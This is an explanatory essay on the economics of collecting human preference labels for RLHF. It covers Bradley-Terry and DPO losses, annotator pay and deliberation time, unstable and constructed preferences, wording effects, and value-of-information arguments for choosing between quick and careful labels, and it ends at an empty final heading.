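# Eliciting human preferences for AI training when questions and deliberation are costly

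## Why preference labels are costly to obtain

A large language model produces text by predicting which words are likely to follow the ones before. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of human writing, which makes it fluent but also liable to reproduce whatever that writing contained, including abuse and falsehoods. So they add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's outputs and training makes the model favour the kinds of outputs they judged better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that RLHF is appealing because success is hard to define formally in many tasks, and people can judge an attempt even when they could not produce a good one themselves.

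Developers have to pay people, called annotators, to answer many thousands of questions. Each answer is a single click, but the annotator has to spend time and effort reading and thinking before making it. Someone then has to check whether the answers are meaningful, usually without an answer key (a set of answers known to be right).

### From a comparison to a trained model

A language model writes two outputs for a prompt, such as a user's question, and an annotator reads both and marks the better one. The question of which output is better is called a comparison, and the annotator's recorded answer is a label. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the remaining steps. If several annotators judged the same outputs, the developer combines their labels, for example by majority. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to score any output as the annotators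 would, and fine-tunes the language model by adjusting its parameters so that it produces outputs with higher scores. Developers use a reward model because fine-tuning requires scores for far more outputs than anyone could read.

To get from clicks to scores, developers commonly rely on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that it is the binary logit, a formula economists have long used for choices between two options. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

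$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives A a 73 per cent chance of winning. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95. Training runs this backwards: it adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability of each label. If the annotator picked A, the penalty is 0.31. If she picked B it is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores together. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would do just as well.

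The same arithmetic shows why annotators' attention matters. If a fifth of the labels are random clicks, A wins 68.5 per cent of the time instead of 73, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.78 instead of 1. Buying more labels of the same quality only makes the estimate of this wrong gap more precise. Random clicks still leave A ahead of B, but hurried readers who favour longer or smoother answers can reverse the order.

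Once the reward model exists, the developer uses it to score the language model's outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty keeps the language model close to the version it started from. Rawat explains that without this penalty, the language model drifts to degenerate text that the reward model mistakenly scores very highly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. Under the penalised objective, the best possible model multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Turned round, this means that the reward equals a constant $\beta$ times the logarithm of new probability over old, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both outputs in a comparison share that term, so it vanishes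 when one subtracts. Let $\rho_w$ be the ratio of new probability to old for the output the annotator chose, and $\rho_l$ the same ratio for the one she rejected. The loss for one label is then

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l\right)$$

DPO also uses the Bradley-Terry model, with the language model's own probabilities in place of the scores. The developer no longer needs a separate reward model or a difficult reinforcement learning loop, but still needs just as many preference labels.

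### The price of asking

Hourly pay varies enormously with who is answering. The Swedish article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, published by Dagens PS, reports that AI trainers earn $31 an hour on average, with simple tasks paying $12 to $25 and doctors earning $110 to $250. The numbers come from Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers and so has an interest in making the work look attractive. The job board AITraining.jobs, on its page *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), gives a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates in early December 2026. In law, medicine and finance, the same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* shows one platform advertising $300 an hour and another $24. Advertised rates can overstate actual pay. Dagens PS also relays a report of a firm that promised Swedish-speaking annotators €26 an hour or more, while workers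 on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3. Academic work pays near the bottom of the range. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how alike the answers of different language models are, paid its annotators $15 an hour on average for 31,250 judgements.

There is less evidence on the price per label. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, estimate $0.10 to $0.70 for each pair that their annotators labelled. Others would probably pay more, since some of the paper's authors did part of the labelling unpaid. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, use $1.30 per sample, derived by dividing a crowdwork bill of at least $60,000 from a 2022 project by the number of samples it produced. This figure covers only labour, at 2022 wages.

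Training also requires many labels. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that made RLHF the standard method, used roughly 30,000 instances of human feedback. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) cites this figure as a sign of how hard such data is to scale. Newer datasets involve more work per item. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company Nvidia, released 40,476 comparisons with three to five annotators on each, or about 121,000 to 202,000 individual judgements. More than 6,400 people took part, and annotators for the technical portions needed a relevant degree or work experience as a software engineer.

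### The price of thinking

Deliberation is the thinking or information-gathering a person does to work out what they prefer. It takes the annotator time and effort, and the amount that goes into each label varies widely. Liu and colleagues report times from 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language reward models, is at the slow end. Its annotators, who had university degrees, checked facts as they went and finished about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. If they ranked all three outputs, that is 4 minutes per pair.

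A label's cost is the time it takes multiplied by the annotator's pay. At $31 an hour, a one-minute label costs about 52 cents and a twelve-minute label costs $6.20. If the annotator is a doctor paid $110 to $250 an hour, the twelve-minute label costs $22 to $50.

The contract determines who pays for the time an annotator spends deliberating. The developer pays if she earns an hourly wage, but her extra time is unpaid if she earns a fixed sum per task or has reached a cap on her paid time. *Humans in the machine*, from Bianet, describes a communications specialist whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. Longer deliberation also doesn't guarantee a better label, because some people have no view on the question to begin with.

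### The price of checking

If a developer had an answer key, it could pay for correct labels and ignore how people arrived at them. Coyne describes two common substitutes. The developer can write some "gold" labels itself and check whether annotators match them, which makes sense when annotators are supposed to apply the developer's own standards to new cases. Or it can measure how often annotators agree with one another, which makes sense when there is a fact they should all converge on. Neither works when the annotators represent a population that disagrees, because an unusual label could be either careless or a real difference in preference that the developer wants to learn about.

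Wang and colleagues had annotators place each comparison on a scale from −3 to 3, then kept the three labels that lay closest together. If even those were more than two points apart, the team discarded the comparison, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that the annotators had missed something, though it couldn't tell which from the spread of the labels. Agreement on the remaining comparisons was high, at 0.89 on a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The team attributes this partly to the filtering. Banerjee and colleagues did no such filtering when two of them labelled the same 50 comparisons for each of two tasks, and they reached a kappa of 0.58 on helpfulness and 0.21 on summaries. The samples are small and the two versions of kappa differ, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is a reason to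 check which comparisons a developer discarded before measuring high agreement.

A second opinion also takes as much work as the first. In *Cheems*, two annotators labelled every item independently, which doubles the 12 minutes before any review. The two discussed any disagreements, and those they could not resolve went through two operations teams to the engineers. When Liu and colleagues had people relabel verified pairs without AI tools, the new labels matched the old on 81 per cent of the objective pairs and 76 per cent of the subjective ones. Annotators without expertise in the field could not judge some pairs, so the choice was to hire a specialist or rely on an AI system with a search engine. Mercor caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI, which is partly why it requires time-tracking software, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*.

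### Where human labels remain

Developers now use people for less of the judging than they did in 2022. In mathematics and programming, a program can often compare the model's answer with a known solution, or run its code against a set of tests, and reward the model accordingly. Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both describe this trend and note that it has a limit, since no test can establish whether a story is engaging. Companies are trying to extend that limit by having people write grading criteria. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report whose title means "Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", describes firms spending billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed criteria for good work in their fields. On one such project, workers wrote a question, an ideal answer and a long list of standards for each task, which took hours. People on these projects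 write criteria instead of choosing between answers, and it isn't clear that this costs less.

For the rest, AI systems do much of the comparing. Banerjee and colleagues calculate that generating a pair of outputs and having another model label it costs one to two cents. Liu and colleagues combine human and AI labels. Annotators verify a "gold" set, and language models label a larger "silver" set using similar gold examples as a guide. The team trains a reward model on silver, tests it on gold, finds the pairs it gets wrong, and sends more pairs like those for labelling. After eight rounds, automatic filters extend the process to tens of millions of existing pairs. Fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification, compared with 26 million in the final training set, yet the team attributes most of the performance gains to the human part. For planning, they assume that a gold label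 costs 50 cents, a silver label 5 cents and automatic filtering 1 cent.

Human labels have therefore become rarer and more influential. A careless label used to be one bad entry among thousands, but in a pipeline like this it can also serve as an example for the models that label the rest of the data.

### Some vocabulary from economics

Rawat treats feedback as something a developer obtains through a mechanism, and warns that annotators may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's reports into an outcome and payments. In annotation, the reports are labels, the outcome is the trained model, and the rules include the pay scheme and the method of combining labels. An equilibrium is a situation, not necessarily a good one, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. If annotators earn a bonus for agreeing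 with each other, everyone reading carefully may be an equilibrium, but so may everyone always choosing the output on the left. A mechanism is truthful, or incentive compatible, if people do best by reporting what they actually believe or prefer. Truthfulness matters most when annotators are strategic, meaning that they choose labels to move the trained model towards their own wishes.

Economists encountered the problem of costly preferences in auctions. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, a bidder who knows what the item is worth to her can do no better than to bid that amount. But suppose she is a builder bidding for a plot of land, and must pay a surveyor to learn what she could build on it. The rules still give her no reason to misstate her best estimate, but they don't ensure that the estimate is any good. Whether the survey is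 worth its fee depends on how likely it is to change her bid and on how high the others will bid. If she skips it, she may end up with land she can't build on. An annotator likewise needs time and effort to form a considered preference, but she has less incentive to put them in because she usually earns the same wage if she skips the reading.

### A case with invented numbers

Suppose a developer wants to improve a chatbot's answers to health questions and buys 1,000 annotator-hours at $30 an hour, for $30,000. Reading two answers quickly takes 2 minutes, while reading them carefully and looking up the claims that matter takes 10. The developer can therefore buy 30,000 quick labels at $1 each or 6,000 careful ones at $5 each. These numbers are invented, though the wage is close to the average that Dagens PS reports.

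One question might be whether a person who takes tablets for high blood pressure can use ibuprofen for a sore back. The first answer is warm, fluent and reassuring. The second is clumsier, but it includes a warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and interfere with some of those tablets, and advice to ask a pharmacist. Someone reading quickly may well prefer the first answer, but would probably change her mind after ten minutes with a reliable reference.

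The developer could also collect five quick labels on each of 6,000 comparisons for the price of one careful label on each. That helps if hurried readers make different mistakes, because a majority vote then cancels many of them. If all five are misled by the same reassuring tone, the vote only makes the error look well supported. The developer could instead split the hours evenly and get 15,000 quick labels and 3,000 careful ones. If it hired doctors at the $110 to $250 an hour that Mercor advertises, the same $30,000 would buy about 720 to 1,640 careful labels.

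## Checking whether annotators have a stable preference to report

Annotators sometimes have no preference between two outputs, but a developer choosing between 30,000 quick labels and 6,000 careful ones has already assumed that they do. People usually answer a question whether or not they have a view on it, so a single click doesn't show whether an annotator has a preference. The simplest check is to ask the same question again, which survey researchers were already doing in the 1950s.

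### Answers without a settled preference

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) reports on interviews that put the same policy questions to the same Americans about every two years over four years. On a typical question, only about 65 per cent of people took the same side in two interviews, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. A rate of 65 per cent is what one would see if 30 per cent of people held a fixed view and the other 70 per cent guessed, since half the guessers would repeat their answer by chance. The least stable answers concerned the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and utilities. Converse thought many people had never considered these questions before the interview and would never consider them again outside one. An answer given under those conditions is called a non-attitude.

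Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that ratings of AI outputs also contain non-attitudes. In one example, a user typed "Hello" and the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The same annotator scored this reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. A stable opinion of the reply is unlikely to produce all three scores.

Other people have some basis for a preference, but form it while answering. Psychologists call this a constructed preference, and Slovic reviews the evidence in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). He and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people two bets in a Las Vegas casino. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But of those who chose the safer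 bet, 87 per cent then set a higher selling price on the riskier one. Slovic's explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the sum one could win, and people don't adjust it accurately for the odds.

In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit these preference reversals, but the reversals still appeared. Later researchers eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Annotators get plenty of repetition but little feedback without an answer key.

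Ghafouri and colleagues describe an AI model that declined to take a position on whether Kanye West is a good role model. One annotator scored the same reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. She might have found it balanced one time and evasive the other, and both readings are reasonable.

An annotator can also answer consistently but interpret the question differently from her colleagues. Of the two answers about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets, annotators who take "helpful" to mean reassuring to someone in pain will prefer the warm one, while those who take it to mean informative will prefer the clumsy one with the warning. Psychometricians say that a question has measurement invariance when it measures the same thing in every group that answers it, and "which is more helpful?" may well lack it. Two annotators who disagree here could have identical values, in which case the developer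 should fix the question rather than build a separate reward model for each of them.

### Evidence from two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two public datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it to the participants, who had no guidelines on what made a reply good. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, from 0 to 100.

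PluriHarms and PRISM were not designed to retest people, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36 per cent) were inconsistent. The PRISM rate is much less certain. It is 20 per cent in the main text (136 of 683 pairs) but 55 per cent in an appendix that uses the same thresholds (24,138 of 43,933). People in PRISM rated up to four models' replies to a single prompt, so if the software matched on prompts alone, the scores in many pairs in the larger count may differ just because one reply was better.

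A stricter search of PRISM found 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical but the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. The team classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and one as a real but unsettled view. They attributed the other four to confusion or careless reading. In one of these, the model repeated the user's message and received scores of 1 and 47.

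These proportions depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. They treated greetings as content on which nobody could have a preference, so it isn't surprising that they classified all 18 inconsistencies on generic content as non-attitudes. And because they examined only inconsistent cases, they could not estimate how common non-attitudes are overall. The repeats also may not have been separate occasions. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, the participant rated two replies from the same model side by side. Two short replies could easily be identical, and a person who scored them differently would not have changed her mind over time. One of the 44 cases is a reply to a user's thanks, which presumably came after the opening turn.

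The PluriHarms test used seven pairs of prompts, three of which the team judged to be the same request in different words. On those three, 71 per cent of rating pairs were within 15 points of each other and 17 per cent were more than 30 apart. One annotator gave 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. The average rating for that pair fell from 80 to 65 between the two wordings, so the wording tended to move people in the same direction. On a pair about finding security flaws in an app, 22 per cent of people moved by more than 30 points, but the averages were only 1 point apart. Averaging over many annotators would therefore remove the inconsistency on the app pair but not on the reactor pair.

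### Removing the inconsistent annotators

According to the paper's abstract, filtering out high-inconsistency annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. Both figures need explanation, starting with the meaning of "inconsistency", because this part of the study doesn't repeat or reword questions.

Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and the team kept the theme labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator and each theme in which she had rated at least five prompts, they calculated

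$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of her ratings drawn at random}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means that the annotator gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme. The team reads a ratio near 1 as a sign that her preferences are weak or absent.

An annotator who reads carefully can also get a ratio near 1. Suppose two annotators rate prompts about self-harm and finance, and each theme includes both innocent and dangerous requests. One annotator gives 90 to everything about self-harm and 10 to everything about finance, so her ratio is 0. The other gives 90 to the dangerous requests and 10 to the innocent ones, whatever the theme, so her ratio is about 1 and the filter would remove her. This is a serious possibility in PluriHarms, because Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each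 seed prompt, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, and then selected 150 prompts across the whole range, with most of them near the middle.

The same confusion could explain why annotators with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings. Those with above-median ratios rated harm 13.19 points lower on average than the rest, and the correlation between ratio and mean rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable annotators are more permissive, but someone who gives low scores to innocent questions about grave subjects will also have a higher ratio and a lower mean rating.

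The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by half as much, about 6.6 points. For the majority verdicts, the team repeatedly drew five annotators and checked whether most of them rated a prompt above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 per cent), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure probably adds these together to get 28 prompts, or 18.7 per cent, although a developer would apply only one of the two filters. Li and colleagues had also deliberately chosen many borderline prompts, whose verdicts change easily.

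The filter may remove real preferences along with noise. A cut at the median removes half the annotators whatever they are like. It probably doesn't single out a demographic group, since age, education, politics and the other traits the team tested predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio. But it disproportionately removes lenient annotators, and this study can't show that they were guessing. A better design would identify unstable annotators by repeating identical questions, then compare their ratings on other questions. It could also give lenient annotators more time to reconsider their ratings. If they were still lenient afterwards, the filter would have been discarding real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering or weighting improves a reward model.

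### Testing the questions before buying the labels

Their practical advice doesn't depend on the disputed ratio. They suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's questions, with at least 20 other questions in between and preferably in another session, so that she can't just repeat an answer she remembers. They also suggest writing a second version of 10 to 15 per cent of the questions. The table gives the costs for a job of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, using their figures where they provide them.

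| Test | What it can detect | Extra cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question in a later session | Non-attitudes and careless reading | 500 labels, or $250 | An annotator who steadily applies her own criterion |
| Change the wording but not the meaning | Preferences constructed from surface features | Time to write the variants, plus 200 labels if some annotators see both versions | The same, and rewordings that did change the meaning |
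| Randomise which output comes first | Choosing by position | None across annotators; a second label to test one person | Any bias unrelated to position |
| Allow "no preference" | Ties and missing views that annotators are willing to admit | No extra questions, but fewer decisive labels | People who guess anyway, or who use the option to skip the reading |

A developer can combine the tests by swapping the order of the outputs in half of the repeats. If annotators agree with themselves 85 per cent of the time when the order stays the same and 70 per cent when it changes, the difference is due to position. Rewording probably takes longer than Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. They allow two to four hours of skilled work for 1,000 variants, or at most about 14 seconds each, and a carelessly worded variant makes a sensible annotator look inconsistent.

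They also want 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. At a 5 per cent repetition rate, an annotator would have to answer 300 to 400 questions, which takes 10 to 13 hours at two minutes per label and 50 to 67 hours at ten. Even with 20 repeats, if her true rate of agreement with herself is 80 per cent, the measured rate will typically be off by about 9 points, so judging and paying individuals based on repeats takes more data. Pooled over all annotators, the same repeats show which types of question produce stable answers well enough to decide what to ask.

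How a developer should treat a "no preference" answer depends on what the annotator meant. If she thinks the outputs are equally good, the developer can record half a vote for each, and training will push their scores together. If she has no idea which is better, it's better to leave the answer out, because it isn't evidence that the scores should be equal. Giving annotators a separate button for each answer would distinguish these cases.

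None of these tests will detect an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring". A developer can look for such annotators by testing for differential item functioning, which means comparing groups of annotators who agree on most questions and looking for the questions on which they disagree. The developer can also interview 10 to 20 annotators about how they understood the criteria. Ghafouri and colleagues include both methods in a research-grade package that adds at least 50 per cent to the cost of annotation. A cheaper precaution is to replace the vague word with specific ones and ask separately whether an answer is accurate, complete and clear.

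### Weak preferences and random choices

An economist might object that unstable answers are not a problem. In random-utility models such as Bradley-Terry, a person's liking for each option varies from one occasion to the next, and how often she chooses an option shows how strongly she prefers it. If an annotator picks A over B 75 per cent of the time, Bradley-Terry scores A 1.1 higher than B. If she picks A 90 per cent of the time, the difference is 2.2. Someone who guesses picks A half the time, which gives a difference of zero, and that seems about right for a person with no preference.

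On this view, filtering out inconsistent answers can make a mild preference look strong, because the inconsistency is evidence that the preference is mild. Suppose the developer puts every question twice to the annotator who picks A 75 per cent of the time, and keeps only the answers that match. She picks A both times in 56 per cent of cases and B both times in 6 per cent, so A now has 90 per cent of the remaining labels, and its lead in log-odds doubles from 1.1 to 2.2.

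Ghafouri and colleagues accept the random-utility reading for many constructed preferences. They object that it doesn't distinguish a weak preference from an absent one, or from answers that vary with something the model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the options. If A wins 90 per cent of the time when it comes first and 60 per cent when it comes second, its lead in log-odds is 2.2 or 0.4 depending on the layout. Randomising the order is an easy remedy, and gives A a 75 per cent win rate and a lead of 1.1. Wording effects are harder to remove, because nobody can randomise over every way of phrasing a question.

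Telling a weak preference from no preference can require asking annotators the same question four times. Suppose annotators repeat their choice 80 per cent of the time when asked twice. It could be that 60 per cent of them have a fixed view and the rest guess, or everyone might lean one way and choose that option 89 per cent of the time. Asking a third time doesn't help, because in both cases 70 per cent of people will give the same answer all three times. If the question is asked a fourth time, 15 per cent of people should split two against two if some are guessing, but only 6 per cent if everyone is leaning. Few developers will pay for four rounds on more than a small sample.

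### Changing the wording on purpose

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to use people's sensitivity to wording. Their subjects compared short paths taken by a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for every coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. The researchers taught all subjects these rewards beforehand, so the researchers knew which rewards a learning algorithm should recover from the answers.

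Suppose one vehicle makes three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin, for −2 points, while another makes three moves straight towards the goal, for −3. The question "Which path do you prefer?" is then ambiguous. People who judge by the points so far (the partial return) will prefer the detour, but people who judge by how far the driving falls short of the best possible decisions (the regret) will prefer the direct route, because the detour requires extra moves later. An algorithm has to assume that people judge by one or the other, and it can learn the wrong rewards if it assumes the wrong one.

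The team asked groups of nine people either the neutral question, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes moved answers towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. The question about decision-making moved them slightly towards regret, but not significantly. Rewards learned from either set of answers, using the matching model, led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from answers to the neutral question.

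In a follow-up with ten people per group, the grid contained tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it had collected, but it significantly shifted their answers towards regret instead. The researchers excluded every "can't tell" answer, so the results don't show whether a clearer question leaves fewer people undecided. The groups were also very small. Most training of language models treats a reply as a single step, where the difference between these models of preference largely disappears, though it would matter more for an AI agent whose work takes many steps.

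Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their experiment changed only how people turned their reward functions into answers, not the reward functions themselves. This is credible because they had taught participants the rewards and could check the answers against them. Annotators judging health advice are not given a reward function, so their answers can't be checked in the same way. Simon (2008) cites the view that people build preferences rather than uncover them. If that is right, the wording of a question may help build the preference that the developer then records.

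If a developer asked which ibuprofen answer would leave the patient better informed about the risks, more annotators would presumably choose the one with the warning, and they would probably be more consistent too. But the developer would have decided that information matters more than comfort. That is reasonable if the annotators' job is to apply the developer's standards, because a precise question tells them clearly which standard to apply. If they are supposed to represent the public, the developer has answered part of the question for them. The developer can measure how much the wording matters by giving different wordings to random halves of the annotators and training a reward model on each half. Where the two models consistently rank outputs differently, the ranking depends on the wording, and buying more labels won't settle which ranking is right.

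## Deciding how much deliberation each answer deserves

Even annotators with a stable preference may need time to find out what it is. The developer in the health example must choose between two-minute labels at $1 and ten-minute labels at $5. Computer scientists Kate Larson and Tuomas Sandholm studied a similar choice for bidders in auctions.

### A model of costly thinking

Larson and Sandholm, in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, assume that a person can stop thinking at any point and act on what she has worked out so far. More effort improves her valuation or, in their *Mechanism Design and Deliberative Agents* (2005), at least doesn't make it worse. Effort also has a cost, which never falls as she does more. To decide whether to continue, she uses a performance profile, a forecast of what more effort will turn up given what she has already found. For example, an annotator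 who has read two reliable sources can expect little from a third if the two agree, but should probably keep reading if they contradict each other.

In this model, deliberation either improves a valuation or refines it. Larson and Sandholm's example of improving is a delivery company bidding for an extra job. The job's value depends on how cheaply the company can fit it into its routes, and finding good routes takes a lot of computing. Another hour of computing may produce a shorter route, which makes the job worth more. Their example of refining is a buyer who suspects that a painting is a forgery. She can find out through research whether it is genuine, but the research doesn't change the painting.

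An annotator who deliberates over an AI answer is mostly refining her estimate of its value. The two ibuprofen answers and the risk to the patient stay the same however long she reads. But if the outputs are exercise plans, she might spend ten minutes working out how to fit one around her job, which makes that plan worth more to her. It isn't worth more to a user who would never do that work, so her careful label could be a worse guide to what users want than her quick one. She might also construct her preference as she reads, as Ghafouri and colleagues suspect many annotators do, in which case she had no earlier value to refine.

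Let $r$ be the effort she has already spent, $r'$ the extra effort she is considering, and $v$ the value she ends up with. Larson and Sandholm define the value of deliberating as

$$VD = E[v(r + r')] - E[v(r)] - \left(\text{cost}(r + r') - \text{cost}(r)\right)$$

where $E$ means the expected, or average, value. She should continue if $VD$ is positive and stop otherwise. If another hour of computing costs the delivery company $20 and makes the job worth $50 more on average, $VD$ is $30 and the hour is worthwhile. She should also try several values of $r'$, because the first minute of a search often finds nothing and the fifth may settle the matter. The formula leaves out what other people are doing, which matters a great deal in their impossibility theorem for mechanisms.

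### The worth of a more precise estimate

The formula needs a further step for refining. Suppose the painting is worth $10,000 if genuine and nothing if forged, and the buyer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is genuine, so her estimate is $6,000. An expert who can tell for certain will move her estimate to $10,000 with probability 60 per cent and to zero with probability 40 per cent, so on average it stays at $6,000. The two expected values in the formula cancel and only the expert's fee remains, so $VD$ is negative. The same is true of any information, because if she expected it to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised the estimate already.

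The expert is still useful, because the buyer may act differently after hearing from him. At a price of $7,000 she wouldn't buy on her own estimate. With the expert's help she buys if the painting is genuine and gains $3,000, which is worth $1,800 on average. At $2,000 she would buy anyway, and the expert saves her from wasting that sum 40 per cent of the time, which is worth $800. At $11,000 she won't buy whatever he says, so his advice is worthless. In general, if $a$ is an action and $s$ is what she learns,

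$$\text{value of information} = E\left[\max_a E[v_a \mid s]\right] - \max_a E[v_a]$$

and she should pay for the information if this exceeds its cost.

In annotation, the action is the label. In the health example, suppose annotator time costs $30 an hour and, again using invented percentages, that quick labels match the annotator's considered view 65 per cent of the time and careful ones 85 per cent. The extra 8 minutes cost $4 and raise the chance of a match by 0.2, so each additional match costs $20. The extra time is worthwhile if a matching label is worth more than $20 to the developer. If careful reading never turns a matching label into a mismatch, it changes 20 labels in every 100 and leaves the other 80 the same.

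The $20 is an average over all 8 minutes. Perhaps the first 4 minutes raise the match rate by 16 points and the last 4 by only 4. Each extra match then costs $12.50 in the first half and $50 in the second, and a developer who values a match at $30 should stop annotators after 6 minutes. The developer could measure the performance profile for its job with a pilot that gives random groups different reading times.

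At a flat fee of $1 per label, an annotator who spent ten minutes on each label instead of two would earn $6 an hour instead of $30, so she needs a contract that rewards deliberation. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of ways to measure agreement between annotators, also warns that flat rates favour speed over accuracy.

### Five quick labels or one careful one

Suppose five quick labels cost the same as one careful label, and the careful label is right 85 per cent of the time. If each quick label is right 65 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 76 per cent of the time, so the careful label is better. But if each quick label is right 75 per cent of the time, the majority reaches 90 per cent and the quick labels are better. The break-even point is about 71 per cent, so a modest error in estimating the accuracy of quick labels can reverse the choice.

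The developer could also put each quick label on a different comparison and let the reward model average out the errors. When considered views split nearly evenly and errors are random, a label that is right with probability $p$ carries about as much information as $(2p - 1)^2$ perfect labels. By that measure, 30,000 quick labels at 65 per cent accuracy are worth 2,700 perfect ones, and 6,000 careful labels are worth 2,940. At 75 per cent accuracy, the quick labels are worth 7,500.

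Some evidence favours spreading labels across more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating a set of documents once each gives more stable rankings of machine translation systems than rating half as many documents twice. Kaufmann and colleagues concluded in 2023 that more labels are generally better, even though quality matters.

The right amount of deliberation also depends on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compares training on cheap, weak labels with training on costly, strong ones. Cheap labels helped most when the budget was small. Under one training method, $17 of labels gave 69 per cent accuracy when weak labels cost one cent each, but only 50 per cent when they cost 50 cents. With $4,097, accuracy was 86 per cent at either price, and the best results came from strong labels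 alone.

### When quick readers share an error

This arithmetic assumes that quick readers make independent mistakes. Suppose 20 per cent of the comparisons are traps like the ibuprofen one, where quick labels are right only 15 per cent of the time, and quick labels are right 90 per cent of the time on the rest. The overall rate is still 75 per cent. But extra votes fix nearly all the mistakes on ordinary comparisons and make mistakes on the traps more likely, so the majority of five is right only 80 per cent of the time instead of 90, and the careful label is again the better choice.

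Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Human-AI Complementarity*, when 475 people checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Judged against labels from high-quality raters, individual ratings were correct 75.1 per cent of the time. Combining an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence raised this only to 80.6 per cent, whereas five equally good, independent ratings would have reached 90 per cent. The team counted every tie as "inaccurate", which may explain part of the gap, but many people probably also found the same sentences misleading.

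Agreement can be a poor sign that a label is right. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two annotators categorized 1,000 Arabic posts about anxiety and agreed on 511. One of the authors then checked every post against the guidelines and changed 120 of the agreed labels, or 23.5 per cent. Most of the changes involved posts that both annotators had put in the leftover category, and 57 of those moved because of a single rule about news reports. A third annotator who had misunderstood that rule would not have helped. The reviewer could also be wrong, but a systematic change like this is easy to check and, if necessary, reverse.

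Before choosing between quick and careful labels, a developer could collect both on a few hundred comparisons. If five quick votes that all agree are wrong much more often than chance would explain, more votes won't help, and the developer should pay for more reading or better sources.

### Thinking harder only where it matters

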